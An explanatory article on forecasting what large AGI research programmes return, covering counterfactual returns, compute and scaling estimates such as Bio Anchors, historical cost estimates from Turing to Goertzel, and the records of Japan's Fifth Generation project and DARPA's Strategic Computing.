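# Forecasting the returns on large AGI research programmes

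## What a forecast of research returns says

A forecast of research returns is an estimate of how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, or how much more likely it would become, if someone funded a large and sustained effort to build it. AGI is AI at least as able as people across nearly all cognitive work. People have estimated what it would take to build AGI since 1950, and governments and companies have occasionally funded attempts. The question of what a large programme would achieve stayed mostly hypothetical until the 2020s, when private companies began to spend far more on AGI than earlier AI programmes had spent.

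### Which AGI, and whose programme

AGI has several definitions. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Some are based on skill at tasks, some on independence in pursuing goals, and one on an effect on society as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Forecasts differ by decades depending on the definition. The study cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Some of that gap reflects a real difference, because the second question also covers deployment in the economy, but some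 probably comes from the wording alone.

People disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Even on a single benchmark, results can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks the first large language models already qualified, and the AGI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks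 a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need. A prediction that some budget "will produce AGI by 2035" is neither true nor false until the forecaster chooses a definition of AGI.

A dedicated programme is people, computing power and money that a state, company or laboratory commits for several years to the stated goal of building general AI. OpenAI is one by its own account, since its charter commits it to trying to build AGI directly. Under the charter, OpenAI also fulfils its mission if its work helps others build AGI, and it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close first and to assist it instead. These terms are unusual for a company, but they are a sound way to measure a programme's contribution, because a programme can add a great deal without building AGI itself and may add almost nothing even if it builds AGI first.

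### The return is a difference

The return on a research programme is the progress it adds beyond what would have happened without the extra funding. Forecasting it therefore takes two predictions, one of progress with the funding and one of progress without it. "This budget will produce major advances" is only the first of these, so it is not enough to show what the budget is worth.

That makes it a conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines the term as a set of forecasts, one for each value the condition might take, and gives the example of global temperature projections under different pollution scenarios. Only one scenario happens, so only the forecast for that scenario can be checked against events. Half of every funding forecast therefore can't be checked, and a proud funder has the least reason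 to examine that half. Sarma and colleagues still want forecasters to work this way, because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance.

The return has two usual forms:

years gained = expected date without the money − expected date with it

change in probability = P(milestone by year *t*, given funding) − P(milestone by year *t*, at baseline)

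The number of years gained is the sum, over every year *t*, of the change in the probability that AGI arrives by *t*. This holds only if both expected dates are finite. Anyone who allows some chance that AGI never arrives has no finite expected date, and must use median dates or probabilities instead.

Suppose a state commits $100 billion over eight years and its laboratory builds AGI in 2036, on schedule. If a private rival that received none of the money would have built it in 2037, the programme's return is one year, even though it fully succeeded. With hindsight, the programme raised the probability of AGI by the end of year *t* by 100 percentage points for *t* = 2036 and by zero for every other year, so a careless choice of *t* can make its effect look total or nonexistent. If there were no rival and nobody else would have built AGI until 2056, the same programme's return would be twenty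 years.

Close rivals are a realistic assumption. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on a race in which leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The return of any one of these companies is probably larger than those gaps suggest. Companies learn from one another's releases, and a leader's results bring investors to its competitors, so without the leader the others would have moved more slowly too. The baseline for one company also differs from the baseline for the industry, so five companies could each have a return of three months while together they account for decades.

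The word "given" in the second formula can mislead, because the chance of an outcome in worlds where the funding happens, P(outcome | funding), can differ from its chance if someone steps in and provides the funding, P(outcome | do(funding)). A return depends on the latter. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* uses an imaginary law to promote Crocs shoes. Booming sales might be likelier in worlds where the law passes because the president signs it only after early sales look good. Similarly, investors tend to pay most when success already looks near, so a plain comparison of funded with unfunded worlds overstates the return.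 It can also understate the return if a government pays for a crash programme because progress has stalled.

In late 2026 several forecasters did this kind of subtraction in reverse, asking how much delay a restriction would cause. After Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since the company's other research carried on, and thought the true figure was a little higher. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled a rule that makes companies wait 60 days before they use each new model for their own research. They found that it would delay superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) by about four months, because the wait applies again with each new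 model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power would cause a delay of roughly a year. All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or from its model, so they are not independent checks on one another. They do show that holding back an input for a given time can delay the outcome by much less or much more than that time.

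### Milestone, speed-up, income

People who say that AGI research "paid off" may mean that a programme reached a technical milestone, that it made the milestone happen sooner, or that it made its funder money. The hypothetical state programme reached its milestone, but not much sooner than it would have been reached anyway. A laboratory that publishes its methods can make AGI arrive sooner and still earn nothing.

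The best-documented confusion of this kind was in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, so someone had to decide when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collects the successive answers. According to documents reported in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that test, a sufficiently profitable product would count as AGI regardless of its capabilities. In October 2025 the companies assigned an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. By April 2026 they had dropped the link to AGI, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue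 through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Income can also come long after a milestone, so a forecast of the milestone alone is not enough to estimate when investors will recover their money. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it changes the economy. They note that productivity gains from electric power reached American factories two to four decades after adoption began. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the same lag can't be assumed for AI.

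### From money to advances

A research budget pays for staff, chips, electricity and time. Researchers use these to run experiments, some of which produce better methods. Those methods are then used to train models, which may or may not be able to do something new. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. Economists model the middle steps with an idea production function, an equation that relates research inputs to the rate of technical improvement.

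When chips, power or experienced researchers are scarce, extra money raises their price or takes them from a competitor, and the world does little more research than before. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by the research group Epoch AI, commissioned by Google DeepMind, lists shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons for progress to depart from its trend. A programme's headline budget also overstates its research budget, because some of what it buys is not used for research. In an example breakdown of a company's computing power, Larsen and Dean assign 64% to improving capabilities and 19% to serving customers, with most of the rest going to safeguards and other research or sitting idle.

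Experiments can find nothing useful, or produce a method that works in a small test but disappoints in a large model. A good method can lack the data it needs. Epoch AI thought public text might run out before 2027, though it expected machine-generated data, images and video to fill the gap. A trained model can also improve on its developers' measure without improving at the work they wanted from it. People who complain that AI is "hitting a wall" usually confuse these failures. Epoch AI found little evidence that the basic relation between computing power and prediction was breaking down, and judged performance on useful tasks to be broadly on trend. It accepted that each further step was getting harder to pay for and supply, but didn't expect any such limit to clearly hold back growth before 2030.

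### Compute, scaling laws and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For the largest models, it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. In pretraining, the first stage, the model mostly learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts it when it guesses badly. Its average error is called the loss. A scaling law describes how loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage, so steady improvement requires compute budgets to keep multiplying.

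Companies rarely publish their loss figures, but Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's and argued that they are the key to following progress in AI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of its own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title, and the data support it. But the data plot loss against date, so they cannot separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods, which would be the most useful information for a forecast of returns. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after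 pretraining but does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

The forecast includes algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods or data that let a model reach the same ability with less training compute. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain test score this year, then at the best guess 10^25 will be enough next year. If the company training it also quadruples its compute, to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, its effective compute (actual compute times the efficiency gain) will be 4 × 10^27, or 40 times what it started with. With the same chips, the multiple would be 8 at the low end of the range and 200 at the high end.

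The best guess, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, looks odd over longer spans. It would make the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, though the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, and much of the rest from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. It cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Those training runs are tiny by current standards, and the pattern may not hold at full size. If it does, a programme that hires researchers without buying chips will improve efficiency more slowly than tenfold a year.

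None of this gives a date for AGI. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute AGI would take, and presents its projections as a minimum, covering tasks on which AI already improves with scale. It thought AI could plausibly prove a substantive new theorem without help before 2030, but had no such trend from which to estimate when. A year later, according to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it.

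## Estimates of what AGI would cost to build

For most of the period since 1950, few people who estimated the cost of AGI considered compute the main expense. Forecasters based their estimates on whatever seemed scarce: programmers' time, artificial neurons, genius and, only recently, computation. Their totals range from $10 million to sums larger than the world economy, partly because they had different machines in mind.

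### Counting the work

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This standard is much lower than AGI, because a machine could meet it without being able to do anyone's job.

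Turing doubted that the machine would need to store more than 10^9 binary digits, about half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to hold. Hardware didn't worry him much. A store of 10^7 digits was already practicable, and electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The hard part was writing the program to fill the store. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and from this he worked out that about sixty people could do the job in fifty years:

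60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

The arithmetic assumes that nobody takes a day off. With 250 working days a year, the job would need eighty workers. If his daily thousand were decimal digits, each equivalent to about 3.3 binary digits, seventeen people could do it without days off. These corrections matter far less than his proviso that nothing goes into the wastepaper basket. Programmers have to test their work and throw parts of it away, and the estimate includes no time for that.

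Turing wanted a faster method and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain has so little mechanism and so many blank sheets that something like it would be easy to program. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as bringing up a human child. The first child machine probably wouldn't be good, so an experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This process would resemble evolution but go faster, because the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause. Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

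The child machine probably made the job shorter, but it also made it impossible to cost. Anyone can count the digits in a handwritten mind. Nobody can count in advance how many child machines will disappoint before one learns well, and Turing offered no figure. Today's models are much closer to his child machine than to his sixty typists, since programmers write a fairly small learning program and training does the rest. (The later Cyc project, which entered common-sense knowledge by hand, was closer to the typists.)

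By October 2010, Ben Goertzel, who leads the open-source AGI project OpenCog, had drafted a 900-page book on CogPrime, the design behind it. He based his cost estimate on the staff he wanted, which included ten AI developers, five programmers for the underlying software, five people for robotics, five to build a virtual world, and five for testing, administration and documentation. Adding himself, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager brought the total to 33. At an average of $130,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $4.3 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million a year to cover hardware and an office, or $25 million over five years. The same project would cost $10 million to $13 million outside the United States, or $35 million in Silicon Valley.

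Goertzel's estimate covered what he called an AGI toddler, a robot or virtual character that could respond sensibly when asked to build something surprising out of blocks. He thought that getting from there to a machine scientist might not take much longer, but he didn't estimate what that would cost.

Goertzel's salary figures are reasonable and his arithmetic is correct, but his five-year timeline is the weak part of the estimate. He allowed that the work might take anywhere from three to eight years, which at $5 million a year would cost $15 million to $40 million. The design also still contained several research problems, each of which he judged to be about the size of a doctoral thesis, and it is hard to predict how long such problems will take to solve. His earlier company, Webmind, was a discouraging precedent. From 1998 to 2001 it had a 45-person team doing AGI research, larger than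 the one he was now asking for, and he valued its prototypes partly for teaching him what not to do. By 2010 he estimated that about 40% of CogPrime had been coded, but conceded that 40% of a brain would not provide 40% of a brain's capabilities.

He had lined up pay for only a handful of people for two years, and even that was not quite certain. Work on that scale could not test an estimate for 33 people. Some wealthy people had told him they would pay if they were confident of success, so he concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration startling enough to bring in the money, which he would have to build without that money.

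Turing's plan would take 3,000 person-years of labour, and Goertzel's would take 165. At Goertzel's rate of pay, the labour for Turing's plan would cost $390 million. Much of the difference arises because Goertzel planned to write less of the mind by hand and expected his artificial toddler to learn a good deal for itself.

### Pricing a copy of the brain

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an explosion of progress once there was a machine, built "say at a cost of $100,000,000", that was good enough to design a better one. He gave no basis for that figure. He also guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop, which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. This guess assumed that people would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

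Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) put the date of AGI at 1978 and its cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion, with a central estimate of $500 million. Good based the cost on the human cerebral cortex, which has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). He worried that this made his figure too high, because electronic parts would soon run a million times faster than neurons. He planned to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and then a small percentage more to reach that of a baby Newton.

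In 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good suggested that $100 billion might be enough to simulate every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each. That is 200 times the middle of his 1962 range ($500 million) and 20 times the top ($5 billion), so the earlier range was too narrow. The target had changed a little, from a machine that could be taught to a simulation of a whole brain, but most of the increase came from raising the price per neuron from about five cents to ten dollars. He also underestimated the number of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, which would cost $860 billion to simulate at ten dollars each.

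Good was more realistic about funding. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine, one far beyond any human intellect, might be worth a million times as much. He nevertheless doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, a thousandth of Keynes's estimated worth, and thought even this might be hard to get "without first building the machine!" By his own figures, the machine would cost several hundred times its likely budget.

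Good's dates slipped too, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, records that by 1970 he expected the machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His method listed the parts but didn't include a design for connecting them. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who pointed out in 1963 that even someone with ten billion circuit elements would have no idea how to connect them into a brain. Good hoped to get round this by starting with partly random connections and training the machine with rewards. This was the same idea as Turing's child machine, and Good had no more idea than Turing how many attempts it would take.

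### Pricing the compute

Ajeya Cotra's report of 2020, usually called Bio Anchors, needed no list of tasks or parts. Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative model would require, and looked for the year in which somebody could afford it. She pictured such a model as able to do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research above all. In outline, the first affordable year is the first year *t* in which

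dollars a developer will spend(*t*) × FLOP per dollar(*t*) ≥ FLOP required(*t*)

Developers can buy more compute over time because they spend more as AI becomes more valuable and because chips get cheaper. Better algorithms also reduce the FLOP required to build AGI, so the gap between the compute developers can buy and the compute they need narrows.

The required FLOP came from biology. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up, and Cotra's median for it in 2020 was about 10^28 FLOP. The evolution anchor takes all the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons, which comes to more than 10^40. Most of the anchors in between take the brain's computing rate as a guide to the size of the model, and then use a scaling law to estimate how many training examples a model of that size needs:

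training FLOP = FLOP per second of thought × seconds of thought per example × number of examples

The middle factor is the horizon, which is how long the model has to work before it gets a usable signal about how well it did. The horizon for predicting the next word is about a second. If a model has to learn from tasks that take a thousand seconds each, about a quarter of an hour, the training run needs a thousand times as much compute. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors. She estimated an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough, given a large but not astronomical increase in compute.

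Ajeya Cotra assumed that one dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, a training run the size of the lifetime anchor would have cost $100 billion, and one the size of the evolution anchor at least $10^23, about a billion times the output of the world economy. In 2022 she found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed, which lowers the cost of the lifetime anchor to a little over $10 billion. By then she guessed there was perhaps a 15% chance of training a transformative model for less than $10 billion.

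In 2020 her median date was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. The correction to the price contributed, but the biggest reason was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because that would speed up everything after it, and a model could probably learn such work from short tasks. She later put her median at 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone than the one in her report. Under the 2020 model, the chance by then was only about 10%. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year.

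The growth rates turned out to matter more than the anchors, although most of the early criticism was about the anchors, and the evolution anchor does look absurd as a basis for a budget. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that removing every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This is because Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by less than two years, and a thousandfold error by between five and six.

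An error in the growth rate costs much more. John Crox, who checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data in 2025, found that effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year. To cross twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance between the lifetime and evolution anchors, takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. (This is a simplification, because spending can't go on multiplying for ever.)

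About three quarters of the miss, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithmic progress, and the rest from computing power, which also grew faster than expected. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure was threefold a year. The tenfold best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter would make the miss far larger. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. She adjusted this downwards because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Her concern was sensible, but the adjustment should have been upwards. Astral Codex Ten explains that efficiency rises much faster at the frontier than on tasks where researchers have already found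 the easy improvements. Cotra had written in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the whole model amounted to the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. That assumption has caused little error so far. He made the better general point that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers that its author more or less guessed, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also thought Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was too low. He objected that she had entered important quantities as single values instead of ranges, which made the final spread of dates too narrow.

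Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard and defends the method as a way to bound the date of AGI. That defence is fair, but the early bound was poor because the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the later version, the result was 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the model's favour because many people now expect AGI around then. This is weak evidence because it compares a forecast with other forecasts.

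Newer models use Cotra's accounting without her biological comparisons. The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It bases the requirement on METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Measured performance is a better guide than biological comparisons, but the measurements have become much less precise. In early 2026, as Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the longest tasks in the set.

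### The steps nobody has listed

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, declined to estimate the cost of work he could not yet specify. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By the end of 1972, while making the case for continued military funding, he was arguing that researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems and that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. In a 1977 interview quoted by Muehlhauser, he said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins should come first.

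The decimals in McCarthy's estimate of 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 Manhattan Projects are a joke, but putting the Einsteins first is a serious claim about research budgets. Once somebody has made the discoveries, the remaining work is engineering, which a fraction of the budget of a wartime crash programme can pay for. If the money comes first, it pays many people to work on problems that nobody has formulated properly. A funder can estimate the cost of the engineering, but no budget can guarantee an Einstein by a given year. McCarthy was also unsure how many geniuses the work would take. *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, by Guillén Torres, gives a 1978 version that adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. This raised the number of geniuses from 1.7 to 8.7 within a year, while the money stayed at 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

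McCarthy's remark points to the most serious objection to cost estimates for AGI, which is that people can only price the steps they already know about. Turing left out work that would be thrown away, and Good left out the wiring. Goertzel knew that he had research problems left, but he budgeted for them as if they were programming. Omissions make an estimate too low, and early successes make steps easy to overlook. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article on the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that they are already on the way to a machine with real intelligence. Researchers who tried to take the next step usually found that the number of possibilities their program had to search grew explosively, along with the cost.

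The objection is right about most of the early estimates, but it doesn't follow that every estimate is too low, because forecasters also fail to list shortcuts. Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years was for a mind programmed by hand, which he saw that a learning machine might make unnecessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made this point against Bio Anchors. He argued that if existing methods were going to need until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better approach first, so AGI would come sooner whether or not deep learning paid off quickly. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but Astral Codex Ten judges that no new approach of that kind had appeared by early 2026 and that deep learning had paid off faster than she expected.

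Estimates based on compute partly escape the objection, because they don't need a list of future improvements. In 2012 nobody could have named the improvements that would let a program match AlexNet with 44 times less compute by 2019. Someone who knew the usual rate of improvement could still have allowed for them, as an insurer allows for fires without knowing which houses will burn. The evolution anchor depends even less on identifying improvements, since evolution produced human intelligence without understanding any of the steps. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* notes that this anchor is the upper-bound estimate in Cotra's report. But a developer who matched evolution's computation would still need an environment as demanding as the one animals evolved in.

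Extrapolating a trend accounts only for discoveries of the kind that produced it. Cotra distinguished steady gains in efficiency from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible, and her data measured the steady gains. If AGI needs something that more compute and better versions of today's methods don't supply, the trend contains no information about what it will cost. So far AI has needed less beyond compute and refined methods than many critics expected. This supports the compute-based method, but the remaining steps to AGI may differ from those already taken.

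The method also leaves out a large part of the cost, even if no breakthrough is necessary. Cotra's condition gives the year in which someone could afford the final training run, which may come well before anyone has built the model. Ten billion dollars for 10^28 FLOP would pay for that run, but not for the salaries, failed runs and years of experiments needed to find out exactly what to run.

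## What earlier large AI programmes returned

Governments and companies have funded large AI programmes before, and the records of those programmes are the most direct evidence of what years of spending on AI research produce. The best known are Japan's Fifth Generation project, the US military's Strategic Computing programme, the Cyc project and the European Human Brain Project. None of them produced AGI, but only Strategic Computing and Cyc had goals close to it. How badly a programme failed also depends a good deal on whose description of its goal one accepts.

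### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, after about three years of preliminary study. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, describes its technical goal as parallel inference, or using many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Writing for ICOT, the institute that carried out the work, Fuchi (1987) said in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* that the project would propose basic technologies for future systems, including machine translation.

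ICOT bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine works out the answers. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Chie's grandparent, the machine picks the rule whose conclusion fits the question, turns the rule's conditions into new questions (who is Chie's parent, and who is that person's parent?), and looks up the answers. A large program generates many such questions, and separate processors can work on some of them at the same time. ICOT designed its own computers for this, with their own programming language and operating system.

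*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the institute's staff at around 100 young engineers. In the tenth year, about 500 more people worked on the project at subcontracted companies.

ICOT's engineers built working machines, but their usefulness was less clear, since the demonstration programs showed little advantage over ordinary computers. Several foreign researchers evaluated the project in 1992. Overbeek, in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, listed advancing logic programming first among its achievements. *Report on FGCS Project* predicted that Japanese industry would draw heavily on ICOT's skills in parallel computing, but found little effect so far on the rest of AI or on software engineering. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* credited the project with raising Japan's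 scientific prestige and giving engineers research experience, which they took back to their companies after three years at the institute. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the economic impact "probably close to zero", though he expected it to become enormous in the long run. It didn't, because computer makers went on building conventional processors. The evaluators were sympathetic to the project (ICOT had invited Overbeek, who had admired it for years), so their doubts are stronger evidence than their praise.

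The much harsher popular verdict was that Japan had tried to conquer the computer industry with thinking machines and failed. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) traces that story to Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In 1981 Feigenbaum praised the project's prospects in an invited speech in Tokyo, then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan meant to become the world's dominant industrial power and that the United States needed a large project of its own. Yet the Japanese plans included no commercial products. In another article, Garvey describes the project as open, international and free of both military influence and the profit motive. American experts later said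 the project had failed to conquer the industry, which its planners had never tried to do.

Garvey is right about this, and others noticed it at the time. Bibel complained that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. John McCarthy, in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), saw the project as Japan's attempt to stop copying foreign science and produce its own, and by that standard it did fairly well. The Fifth Generation was not a failed attempt at AGI, but it did spend a lot of money on a kind of computer that hardly anyone else wanted. Garvey also reports that the ministry wanted new hardware and AI software for the Japan of the 1990s, and very little of either reached the public. JIPDEC (1993), a Japanese computing body that had helped plan the project, set aside two further years solely to spread the technology.

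### Strategic Computing

American industry and government acted on Feigenbaum's warning within months. Thirteen companies formed a research consortium called MCC, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Strategic Computing. Britain's Alvey programme ($500 million) and Europe's ESPRIT ($1.5 billion over five years) were part of the same international competition.

DARPA's 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". According to Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, also called *Strategic Computing* (2002), this meant machines that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a human. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the work as a pyramid. Research facilities at the bottom would lead to better chips, better chips to faster parallel computers, and faster computers to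 AI software. The plan assumed that all these layers would mature together. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for products, so the plan also named three: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an assistant for air force pilots and a battle-management system for the navy.

Roland and Shiman never found an account of the cost and had to file a freedom-of-information request. The total came to $1,000,417,775.68 over eleven years. This figure is inexact because secret funds also passed in and out of the budget, though a former DARPA manager thought the money coming in roughly equalled the money going out.

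The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts federal spending on AI research from 1984 to 1988 at about $1,046 million with Strategic Computing and $611 million without it, so the programme supplied some $435 million. Other federal spending on AI nearly tripled over the same years, from $57 million to $159 million, so Strategic Computing probably didn't just replace money that AI researchers would have received anyway.

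All three products needed expert systems. *ARPA and SCI* (2018), Gwern's review of Roland and Shiman's history, quotes the figures behind the plan. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. The best systems of the early 1980s had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. At MYCIN's pace, writing that many rules would have taken more than 1,250 person-years, so DARPA paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop a generic expert system adaptable to all three products. The faster computers arrived, but neither company produced the generic system. About four years into the programme, Jack Schwartz, by then head of the computing office, ended both contracts.

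The army's vehicle weighed eight tons and used a camera to find the road. It could distinguish tarmac from the dirt beside it until other heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the tarmac. Shadows and low autumn sunlight glinting off pebbles in the road surface also caused errors. In 1986 the engineers fitted a camera that turned to follow bends, and the vehicle began veering from side to side until it ran off the road. They soon corrected the software but still had to scrap the camera's mounting, because the 40-pound camera stripped the mounting's gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly.

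DARPA eventually cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though some components of the assistant proved useful. The navy got two expert systems that helped with planning and analysis. Roland and Shiman note that vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising, were the greatest disappointments, while speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their 1983 goals. By the early 1990s DARPA had redirected the effort towards high-performance computing and stopped talking about machine intelligence, and Congress never asked for an accounting.

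Strategic Computing had substantial by-products. Gwern observes that many later designs for parallel computers go back to projects DARPA paid for in these years. A service called MOSIS let researchers email a chip design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars, and handled 1,880 projects in 1989. But Kahn had funded MOSIS before Strategic Computing began, so only what the programme added to MOSIS counts as part of its returns.

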